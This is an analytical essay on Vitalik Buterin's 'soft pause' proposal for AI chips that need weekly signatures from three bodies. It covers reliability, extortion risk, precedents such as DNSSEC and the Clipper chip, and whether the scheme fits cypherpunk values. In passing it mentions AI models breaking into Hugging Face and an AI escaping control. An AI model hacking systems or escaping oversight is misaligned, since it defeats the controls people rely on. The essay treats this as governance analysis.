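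Letting a body that fails to sign try again the next day is a less drastic way to prevent accidents than dropping a signature. If each attempt independently works 99% of the time, a body with two attempts will miss only one week in 10,000, which is the 0.9999 case. The bodies could sign a few days early to leave time for a second attempt, but they would then commit to each week a little sooner. A second attempt doesn't help when a body refuses for a bad reason.

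### Pressure, bargaining and broken codes

A government can stop the chips by persuading a single body to refuse, but to keep them running it has to win over every body that might refuse.

Some governments might want the signatures to stop for selfish reasons. Suppose country A has 60 units of compute, of which 3 are in old chips without modules, and country B has 20 units, of which 6 are in old chips. A has three times as much usable compute as B while the signatures continue, but half as much once they stop. B would gain from a pause whether or not any AI was dangerous, and could get one by bribing or threatening a single organisation.

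A signer could also bargain for its own benefit, asking for money or a change of policy in return for the next week's approval. Something similar happened when the Security Council had to keep renewing its permission for UN aid convoys to enter Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The Council allowed four border crossings in 2014. Russia used its veto, and the threat of it, to cut them to two and then to one during 2020. In July 2023 it vetoed a renewal, and the permission lapsed. Those renewals came every six or twelve months, whereas Buterin's three bodies would each have a chance to bargain every week, or 156 chances a year in total.

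A treaty could list the only grounds on which a body may refuse to sign, and require it to publish its reasons. This would discourage extortion, but it would also make an honest refusal harder. An official who suspected that an AI had escaped control but could not yet prove it might have to sign.

A thief would have to steal all three keys to get around a pause, but this protects the pause only while nobody can calculate a secret key from the public one. All three bodies would probably use the same standard signature scheme, so a method that broke one key would break the others too.

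This risk became more pressing in December 2026. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, a newsletter on AI, three US government agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. The government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Thezvi was still waiting for more clarity.

A software update can't change the signature method of a chip whose public keys are wired permanently into its circuits, and the chip might be in use for years. As a precaution, each body could use a signature based on a different mathematical problem, so that a single discovery could not break all three. The module would need a larger circuit to check three kinds of signature, but that seems a minor drawback.

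### The internet's signing ceremonies

In the domain name system, a few signatures already serve machines all over the world. The system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. At the top is the root zone, a short list that tells computers where to look up endings such as .org. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that nobody has altered this list.

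ICANN, a non-profit based in California, keeps the most important secret key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, one in California and one in Virginia. About four times a year, its staff hold a ceremony at one of the sites, which ICANN broadcasts. Volunteers from several countries hold the physical keys to the boxes that store the devices' activation cards, and at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site must take part. The ceremony authorises the working keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the list for about the next three months.

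Buterin's signers could copy much of this. If each body divided its key among seven people and needed any three of them to sign, no single official could lose the key, sell it or give it up at gunpoint. If each person were available 90% of the time, a body would have fewer than three signers in only 0.018% of weeks, and absences at the three bodies would cause an accidental stop in about 2.7% of years. But five of the seven would have to refuse before their body withheld its signature. A body that wanted fewer refusals to be enough for a stop would need a higher threshold, which would make accidental stops more likely.

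The ceremonies are a weaker precedent for the timing. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one by four days. This didn't affect the internet, because the existing signatures were valid for several more weeks, but a weekly scheme would have little room for such a delay. Two months later, when the pandemic made travel difficult, ICANN signed enough material for nine months. Signing so far ahead was sensible for the internet but would defeat the purpose of a weekly permit.

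The volunteers also have a much easier job than Buterin's signers would. They check that staff follow the procedure, and don't decide whether the internet stays on. Network operators want the signatures to work, whereas chip owners in a pause would be looking for a way around them. ICANN can also replace its key, which it first did in October 2018, a year later than planned, after finding that some networks weren't ready. The root zone therefore shows that a small group can produce globally trusted signatures for years, but not whether such a group would dare to withhold one.

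### Equal limits, or a lead first

Governments already regulate AI hardware, mainly through American export controls that restrict which chips China may buy. Buterin objects that these controls are based on a philosophy of "we trust our side, but not the other side". He has the same objection to a plan from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. As Buterin describes it, the United States would race to a decisive advantage in AI and then essentially force China to accept a limit on how many machines it may run.

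In Buterin's view, this could give both countries reason to cut corners during the race and leave one country dominating the rest afterward. He called such dominance a source of risk in *My response to AI 2027*. In the summer of 2026, a leading American company's models broke into Hugging Face, which gives his view some support because it shows that an American lead does not guarantee control.

There is a serious case for using export controls to widen America's lead over China. The controls already exist, and they need neither China's consent nor a new generation of chips. A country that is far enough ahead can also slow down and test its systems without losing its lead. America's lead is currently small. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Anyone who wants America to have time for caution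 therefore has a reason to widen the gap. For those who mainly fear an authoritarian government having the strongest AI, it also matters a great deal which country builds it first.

The plan is weakest when the leading country has to use its lead to make AI safer. That country would have to slow down voluntarily after years of telling its companies to hurry, and China would have to accept the terms peacefully.

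LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written after several company leaders called for slower development in September 2026, explains why China might not agree to slow down. If the United States and China agreed to limit the use of AI to improve AI, but the United States kept restricting China's supply of chips, China would give up its best chance of catching up, which is to find better algorithms, and would stay behind in hardware. It would therefore be better off without a deal. LawAI adds that if China expected to stay behind permanently, it might even consider attacking the chip factories in Taiwan.

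LawAI proposes trading one restriction for the other. China would agree to the limit on AI-driven research, and the United States would give it access to the world's chips on equal terms. The United States would keep its export controls until a deal was reached, because it could not bargain with a restriction it had already lifted. Export controls can therefore be a step towards equal limits if the country imposing them is willing to give them up, a possibility that Buterin overlooks in his criticism.

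Their value in bargaining is uncertain, though. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that few Chinese orders were coming in, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If so, China still has good reason to want the better chips, but America's offer loses value each year if China can do without them.

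Buterin's phrase "equal footing" could mean an equal percentage cut or an equal ceiling, and China may care which. His signatures would treat every chip alike, so if America had ten times as much compute as China and both lost 90% of it, America would still have ten times as much. The nuclear agreements that LawAI cites as a precedent instead gave the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal numbers of weapons. A government that is behind has much less reason to accept an equal percentage cut than an equal ceiling. The soft pause may be easier to accept than a permanent limit because it is short, but China would first have to put modules into its own chips, and it could reasonably ask for something in return.

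### An agreement led by two countries

Scher and colleagues would leave control with the countries that have the most power over AI. Under their proposed agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could later admit others. The council would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. By their estimates, training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

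The plan keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. It also predicts that the two leading powers together could persuade nearly every other country to join. The agreement has to include other countries because, if only those two stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. A country caught working towards superintelligence would face diplomacy and sanctions first, and possibly stronger action to disrupt the project.

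This plan handles enforcement better than Buterin's. His three bodies can withhold a signature, but unlike America and China, they have no power over a country that makes chips without modules. The two governments would also check each other by their own means, with the agreement's support, so neither would have to rely on an international official's word.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues defend is less equal than Buterin wants. The United States and China, both nuclear-armed, would write the rules for everyone without needing a neutral body's consent. Export controls would apply to countries outside the agreement, which revives the division between trusted and untrusted countries but puts China on the trusted side. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider both better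 than an uncontrolled race.

The two designs could be combined, with America and China enforcing the installation of modules and the inspections, and the three signers deciding only whether the chips run. But each government would then have to let an outside body switch off its most valuable computers, which it would not have to do under the Executive Council.

### Armies and the remaining chips

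When Buterin supported a treaty on advanced hardware in July 2025, he warned that armed forces and the organisations close to them would push hard for an exemption. "This must not be allowed", he wrote, because AI progress confined to the military might make the world more dangerous. He did not explain why, but it follows from the rest of his argument that if civilian laboratories stopped and military ones did not, the most advanced work would continue in secret and nobody else would have AI good enough to defend against it.

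Existing treaties differ on whether they exempt militaries. Countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, but the standard agreement lets them withdraw some of it from inspection to fuel naval submarines. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies fully to armed forces, and inspectors have watched governments destroy their military stockpiles. However, most armies no longer valued chemical weapons very highly when they accepted the convention.

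Because the signatures work on every device, the three signers can't exempt an army. But governments could do so earlier, by writing an exemption into the treaty, ordering military chips without modules, or closing secret sites to inspectors. An army could also buy up older chips before the modules arrived, without breaking any rule.

A pause could meet Buterin's target and still leave armed forces with all the working AI compute. Suppose they hold 5% of the world's AI compute in chips without modules, and every other chip stops. Compute would fall by 95%, within his range of 90 to 99%. In a world with ten million equally powerful chips, the armed forces would have 500,000, enough for almost five projects the size of GPT-6 Astra. To prevent a military monopoly, a treaty would therefore also need to limit how much uncontrolled compute any one organisation may keep. Governments would have to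 open military data centres to inspectors to enforce that limit, and they have rarely accepted such intrusive inspections of equipment they still wanted to keep.

### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It was due to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

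Bessent described the aims in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The channel would help anyone deciding whether to stop the chips, but it would connect the two governments, so an independent signer would need access too.

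Six days later Washington tightened its chip controls. The new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent them, and it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. The rule is the kind of one-sided limit that Buterin dislikes, though LawAI would say it gives America more that it could trade away later.

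Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

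The promise concerns who gives the order to attack. Even if both armies kept it, either could still train the most powerful AI in the world, so it does nothing about the exemption that worries Buterin. These accounts of the talks also don't mention a limit on compute, a shared switch or an outside body with a veto. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI needs careful watching, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

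The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree an AI "pact" at the following summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a report by Politico, says he will probably begin with private talks and needs American and Chinese approval. A group of middle powers would have some influence, since the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential suppliers to the chip industry. But American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the group probably could not put modules into them if Washington objected.

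## Is the soft pause consistent with cypherpunk values?

In *d/acc*, Buterin calls d/acc an extension of the values behind cryptocurrency, which he lists as decentralisation, censorship resistance, and an open global economy and society. He doesn't explain how a weekly permit for chips fits those values. Someone who thinks it does could argue from four premises:

1. Cypherpunks oppose surveillance, selective control and unaccountable power.
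2. The scheme identifies no user, cannot single anyone out, and gives the signers one narrow power.
3. It restrains the largest holders of compute.
4. Unchecked superintelligence threatens freedom more than the scheme does.

If all four hold, the pause avoids what the cypherpunks fought against and helps to protect what they fought for.

### What cypherpunks oppose

The first premise fits Hughes and May, who did not want anyone else to hold their keys. It also fits most of what the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, requires of its own work: censorship resistance, free and open-source code, privacy and security. But the foundation also wants users to have the final say over their "identities, assets, actions, and agents". The premise leaves out this kind of control, which owners lack if their chips need three outsiders' approval.

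The soft pause is also hard to reconcile with Buterin's own words. Blockchain Commons quotes him as wanting cooperation without "coercion, domination or rugpulling". Rugpulling is crypto slang for suddenly taking away something people rely on, and a pause would do this to anyone whose work depends on a data centre.

A defender of the pause can reply that cypherpunks wanted this control for individuals. Hughes expected no help from corporations and didn't write his manifesto to protect them. That answers a company's complaint about its hundred thousand idle chips, but not the objection of a doctor who rents a server to run a private AI model on patients' records because her own computer is too slow. The pause would take away a tool she uses to keep those records private.

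### What the signers would learn and control

The second premise is true of the signatures themselves, because the three bodies sign the same number for every machine and receive nothing back. Enforcement is more intrusive, because inspectors need to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and where those chips are. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that states would be reluctant to let one another inspect their advanced hardware.

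A register of data centres is much less intrusive than a register of people. An inspector can examine a module without learning who rents the machine or what they use it for. A cypherpunk could accept the register and object only if inspectors began asking for customers' names or data.

The phrase "one narrow power" is more misleading. The signers could only let the chips run or stop them. But a mayor who could only turn a whole city's electricity on or off would have a similarly narrow power. The signers would have little power over any one person's machine but a great deal over everyone's at once.

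### Who would lose the most

Exempting consumer devices supports the third premise. Suppose 5% of the world's compute is in consumer devices, 3% is in old data-centre chips without modules, and the other 92% is in data-centre chips with modules. When the signatures stop, 8% of the compute keeps running, and consumer devices make up five-eighths of it. People with their own computers would then have far more working compute relative to the large laboratories than they had before.

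But people who rent their computing would lose access along with the AI labs, while an army with a stock of old chips could keep using them. The restraint also ends with the pause, when the largest companies switch their machines back on and own the same share of the world's compute as before.

Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc writer behind the name "Beff Jezos", rejects this way of limiting the powerful. He runs Extropic, a hardware company, and debated Buterin on a podcast that a16z reposted in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon thinks broad technological acceleration is the best way to counter monopoly. If new technology keeps arriving quickly and reaches everyone, today's leader may soon lose its advantage.

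Buterin answered a version of this argument in 2023. According to the crypto news site Unchained, he objected that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, and he expected unrestrained competition in AI to end the same way. The cost of training the best models supports his view, since few organisations can assemble 100,000 chips. A pause would stop the leader for a while, but it wouldn't make training cheaper for smaller competitors, who would need other help to catch up.

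### Weighing one danger against another

Buterin fears that AI could let a regime rule forever, or leave humans with no say over their own future. If he is right, cypherpunks who reject the pause to protect their freedoms could lose all of those freedoms.

Cypherpunks have good reason to distrust the argument that a serious enough danger justifies giving someone else a key. In *Cyphernomicon*, May predicted that officials would attack private communication by invoking the "Four Horsemen": drug dealers, money launderers, terrorists and paedophiles. Denning made the same kind of argument when she warned about organised crime.

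The two cases differ in ways that help Buterin's argument. Police who can't read a message may still catch the criminal by other means, and a society can recover from a crime they fail to prevent, but not from a permanent AI dictatorship. Buterin also counts governments and their armies among the likely causes of the disaster, whereas Denning wanted to trust governments with more power.

Even so, the fourth premise compares the wrong quantities. The danger from the switch should be compared with the danger from AI that the switch would remove, because most of the danger from AI might remain. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of permanently ending human freedom and the pause would prevent a fifth of those outcomes. The switch would then remove 2 percentage points of risk. If the switch itself had a 3% chance of leading to permanent tyranny, building it would make things worse, even though AI is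 over three times as dangerous as the switch.

Nobody knows the true numbers, but the example shows that someone can be very worried about superintelligence and still consistently oppose the switch. It also shows why the design matters, since a switch that is harder to abuse can be worth having even if it prevents less harm.

### The Clipper chip

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. Manufacturers would put it in telephones, where it would encrypt calls by a method that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key, K. The government would split K into two parts, giving K1 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and K2 to the Treasury Department. To recover the key, someone had to combine the parts bit by bit:

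K = K1 ⊕ K2

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. Either part alone looks like a random string and reveals nothing about K.

During a call, the chip also transmitted its serial number and an encrypted copy of the call's key. Police with legal authority could read the serial number, obtain both parts of K from the agencies, and use K to unlock the call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round this. The receiving chip checked this transmission with only a 16-bit checksum, so a caller could try random fakes until one passed. That took an average of about 65,000 attempts, or roughly 42 minutes, and police could not use the fake to unlock the call. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

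Clipper and the pause chip both put a control in hardware and divide it among several institutions. Adding another institution would have made a Clipper user safer, but it makes a chip owner's machines easier to stop. Suppose each institution has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure, independently of the others. The chance of an improper wiretap is 1%, because both agencies must give in. The chance of an improper pause is 27%, because only one of the three bodies needs to give in.

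The pause chip is much better for privacy than the Clipper chip. Clipper let officials secretly listen to a chosen person, whereas a pause would reveal nobody's data and everyone would notice it. Buterin's rule could also be public, unlike the NSA's method. But the government presented Clipper as voluntary, and people could buy a different phone, while the pause depends on nearly all industrial buyers having no alternative.

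### Trusted computing

In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies promoted "trusted computing", in which a small security chip in a personal computer would keep a record of the software the machine loaded. Each time a program loaded, the chip combined the program's mathematical fingerprint with the existing record and fingerprinted the result, so nobody could later remove a program from the record. The chip could sign the record and send it to another company, a process called remote attestation.

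Remote attestation could help an employer detect a hacked laptop, but it could also let a film company refuse to send films to any computer whose software allowed copying. Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" because it would let outsiders use a machine against its owner. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested an "owner override" that would let the owner make the chip sign any record he chose. He could still detect intruders, but no outside company could use the record to dictate what software he ran.

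The pause chip must obey the signers even when its owner wants something else. This is the closest resemblance between the two technologies, and no change to Buterin's design could remove it. An owner override would make the chip useless, since every owner who wanted to keep running would use it.

| | Clipper chip | Trusted computing | Pause chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Telephones | Personal computers | Data-centre chips |
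| What outsiders learn | What people say on a call | Which software is running | Nothing |
| Can outsiders single out one device? | Yes, by its serial number | Yes, by refusing to serve it | No |
| Can the owner avoid it? | Yes, by buying another phone | Often, by giving up some services | Only with old or illegal chips |

Free software advocates have nevertheless treated industrial machines differently from personal ones. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, changed its main licence to stop manufacturers from selling devices that contain free software but reject an owner's modified version of it. The rule covers products normally used at home but not industrial equipment. This suggests that someone can defend people's control of their own computers without claiming the same control for every data centre, though the foundation was deciding how far a copyright licence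 should reach, which doesn't amount to approving a kill switch.

### Is the switch credibly neutral?

Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality*, called a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. A government that offers every inventor a 20-year monopoly meets this standard fairly well. A committee that distributes $1 billion among cancer researchers doesn't, because it has to choose whom to pay. He gave four rules for building such a mechanism, and they give a mixed result for the pause chip:

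- **Don't write in specific people or outcomes.** The module names no owner, but it does name three signers. Lawmakers could also favour a company by defining "industrial-scale" hardware so that its best-selling chip falls just outside.
- **Use open code and let the public verify that the mechanism follows its rules.** A published module and published signatures would satisfy this, although outsiders still couldn't see why a body had refused to sign.
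- **Keep it simple.** A mechanism with fifty settings gives its designer many places to hide a privilege. Buterin's module has very few, far fewer than a flexHEG with adjustable rules.
- **Don't change it often.** Permanently wired keys fit this rule, but they also make it hard to replace a lost one.

The chip fits less well with another part of the essay, where Buterin wanted most of the information behind a decision to come from the people taking part. In a market, for example, buyers decide which company goes bankrupt. Under the soft pause, three bodies make a single yes-or-no decision each week, with no input from chip owners or the public. These signers look more like the moderators in one of his examples, who remove whatever posts they judge to be prejudiced, though the signers can't single out individual chips the way moderators can single out posts.

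People must also see that everyone else regards the mechanism as fair, or they will expect others to abandon it. China's questions about whether Nvidia's H20 has a kill switch show how hard it would be to achieve this with a chip that American companies design.

Buterin warned in the same essay against demanding perfect neutrality. He wrote that a mechanism can be credibly neutral "and terrible", and that people should sometimes accept a less neutral one until they find something better. This counts against his refusal to allow exemptions, even a narrow one for hospitals, although armies would soon ask for an exemption too.

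### From data centres to laptops

A cypherpunk who accepts the module in data centres may still worry that governments will later require it in laptops. Buterin replies that people would find it annoying to go online for a signature every week and would resist.

In 2013, Microsoft announced a similar requirement for its Xbox One games console, which would have to connect to the internet at least once every 24 hours or its games would stop working. Customers were furious, and Microsoft dropped the requirement within two weeks. But customers could also buy Sony's rival console instead, which Sony promised would have no such rule. Sony could not have made that promise if the law had required a module in every console.

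Checks that happen unnoticed have met much less resistance. Adobe's design programs confirm their licences online about once a month, and most customers have little reason to think about it. The security chip from the trusted computing plans also spread to ordinary homes. In 2021 Microsoft made a version of it a requirement for Windows 11. People complained about having to replace old computers, but the requirement stayed. (The chip mostly protects passwords and encrypted disks, and it doesn't need anyone's weekly approval, so only its spread is comparable.)

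Buterin's target of a 90% cut in the world's compute creates pressure to extend the scheme to consumer devices. If those devices ever held more than 10% of that compute, stopping every data-centre chip would not be enough to meet the target. Better algorithms would add to the pressure by letting each laptop do more. Officials would then have to accept a weaker pause or put modules into people's computers, and in an emergency they might well choose the modules.

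Buterin avoids this conclusion by treating the pause as a stopgap that defences should replace before laptops become powerful enough to matter. That is a better reply than annoyance, but it depends on the defences being ready in time. A treaty could add some protection by banning the module from consumer devices, but buyers would need a way to check that manufacturers complied.

### Open hardware and campaigns for regulation

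Buterin has repeatedly argued that people should be able to check the technology they depend on. In *d/acc* he complained that most leading projects in medicine, brain-computer interfaces and hardware are proprietary, which makes it harder for the public to trust them. In September 2025 he published an essay calling for openness and verifiability at every level of computing, from the chip up.

Open designs would help with both worries about the pause module, because independent experts could confirm that a data-centre module only checks signatures and that a laptop has no module. But the owner of a pause chip could read the whole design and still have no right to alter it. Free software gives people the right to do both, and the Ethereum Foundation asks for code that is "Free, as in Freedom".

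Buterin has been more wary of campaigns to regulate AI. In 2021 he gave a large amount of the cryptocurrency SHIB to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that later organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause. He expected FLI to raise $10 million to $25 million by selling it, but it raised about $500 million. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he distanced himself from the organisation on 13 March 2026 because it had turned to large-scale political and cultural campaigning. He warned that such campaigns can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it.

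Buterin's example was FLI's plan to make AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. He argued that people can get round such refusals in many ways, so anyone who relies on them may end up wanting to ban open-source AI and then help one trusted company dominate the world. This would "make the rest of the world your enemy". MEXC adds that he criticised rules that exempt national security agencies, which he considers a major source of risk themselves. He had recently put about $40 million into open-source technology for keeping people safe.

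The pause chip avoids some of these faults. It doesn't have to detect dangerous requests, so nobody could bypass it with clever wording, and it doesn't restrict open-source software. But no government would require the chip without a campaign by the kind of political movement Buterin distrusts, and that campaign would have to reach every country with an advanced chip factory.

He doesn't reject all such movements. In the same post, he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports, for uniting people around keeping humans in charge. He seems to object mainly to campaigns that would give one group power over others, and the pause would fail that test if legislators exempted the military.

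### Three verdicts

One possible view is that the soft pause is fully consistent with cypherpunk values. Buterin comes closest to this view. He proposes the chip in an essay about decentralisation and presents its lack of exemptions as an advantage, but he doesn't directly argue that the pause fits cypherpunk values. No other crypto writer, e/acc advocate, libertarian economist or AI safety researcher seems to have explicitly defended this view.

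Another reading is that the pause violates cypherpunk values but an emergency could justify it. Buterin's wording fits this reading better. He would turn to the hardware pause only if liability proved too weak, use it only in a critical period, and then rely on other defences. In a May 2026 podcast, Buterin and colleagues discussed "sanctuary technology" as a way to provide safety without removing individual freedom. The pause removes some freedom, so it makes more sense as an exception to that programme than as part of it.

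Several AI safety researchers support emergency restraint on AI. Carlsmith wants the world to be able to slow AI down, Kokotajlo wants countries to coordinate on superintelligence, and Lifland wants the United States to pause research soon. None of them bases this on cypherpunk values, so they support similar policies without arguing that the soft pause is consistent with those values.

The third view is that the pause contradicts cypherpunk values, even in an emergency. David Reber of Nvidia came closest to arguing this when he compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, although he was defending his company's products and was mostly worried about hackers. Unchained's 2023 column described d/acc as rejecting control of technological progress by any small group. The three signing bodies in Buterin's proposal are a small group, but he proposed them after the column appeared.

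According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon, an e/acc advocate, prefers acceleration, and his debate with Buterin included a segment called "Should AI be slowed down?" Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, took part in the debate and has recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". But someone can oppose a pause because they think it would fail or cost too much, as the critic quoted by Coinlive did, without thinking it betrays cypherpunk values.

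Libertarian economists appear to have said nothing about the chip. Robin Hanson, one of the best known who have written about AI risk, has proposed strict liability for developers whose AI gets out of control. His proposal is close to Buterin's first choice and does not settle the question of the pause.

### If the signers attach conditions

If one of the three bodies refused to sign next week unless every data centre recorded its customers' identities, the scheme would produce the surveillance that its design was supposed to avoid, even though the chip would work exactly as before.

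A signing body could also threaten one company, for example by refusing to sign until the maker of an encrypted messaging app gave the police access. The all-or-nothing rule wouldn't protect the app's maker. Other companies would have a strong reason to press it to give in, because their machines would be at risk too. The second premise is therefore too strong, since signers could still target a particular person or company without being able to single out their chips.

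A treaty could forbid such conditions, but the claim that the scheme is fully consistent with cypherpunk values would then depend on officials obeying it. The cypherpunks trusted code because they didn't want to depend on officials' compliance with the law.

The emergency verdict is compatible with some conditions for restarting. The National University of Singapore published a criticism of Anthropic's discussion of a pause. The criticism raised the questions of what researchers must achieve before development can resume and who would verify it. Any answer to those questions is a condition for signing again. Requiring all developers to repair a dangerous flaw before the restart would fit an emergency power if the bodies had published that kind of condition beforehand. Requiring customers' names would not fit, because the bodies would be using the emergency to obtain something else.

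Someone who thinks the soft pause contradicts cypherpunk values would see even a reasonable condition for signing as a warning, because it shows that whoever can withhold a signature can also make rules.

### If the pause never ends

A single body could keep the chips off by refusing to sign, even after the danger has passed or while people disagree about whether it has. The same NUS article describes a pause without criteria for ending it as "merely a deferral".

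The scheme would still identify nobody and treat every chip alike, so those parts of the case for consistency would still hold. But it would no longer be accountable to anyone, and it would fail on the first premise. The emergency verdict would fail completely, because the exception would be permanent.

Buterin suggested remedies for this kind of problem in 2020. An imperfectly neutral mechanism could have a time limit, or its rewards could fade unless people explicitly renewed them. The pause chip instead puts the time limit on the owner, whose permission expires every week, while the signers keep their power for as long as the chip lasts.

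Engineers could reverse this default after two years. If 104 weeks passed without an approval, the module would let the chip run unless all three bodies had signed an extension. The owner would have a reason to hide an extension from the module, so the module would have to require a recent proof that the public blockchain contained none. It would also need a clock that the owner couldn't set forward. Any one body could then start a pause, but all three would have to agree to continue it beyond the limit Buterin proposed.

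Without a time limit, people would have no practical way out of a pause. Buterin recommended in 2020 letting users leave a mechanism that goes wrong, as people can abandon a blockchain by agreeing to run different software. Chip owners can't escape a rule in their hardware that way. Only someone with access to an advanced factory could make replacements, so governments might escape a permanent pause while ordinary people could not. A time limit built into the module would make the emergency verdict much easier to defend, although the chips might then restart while the danger remained.
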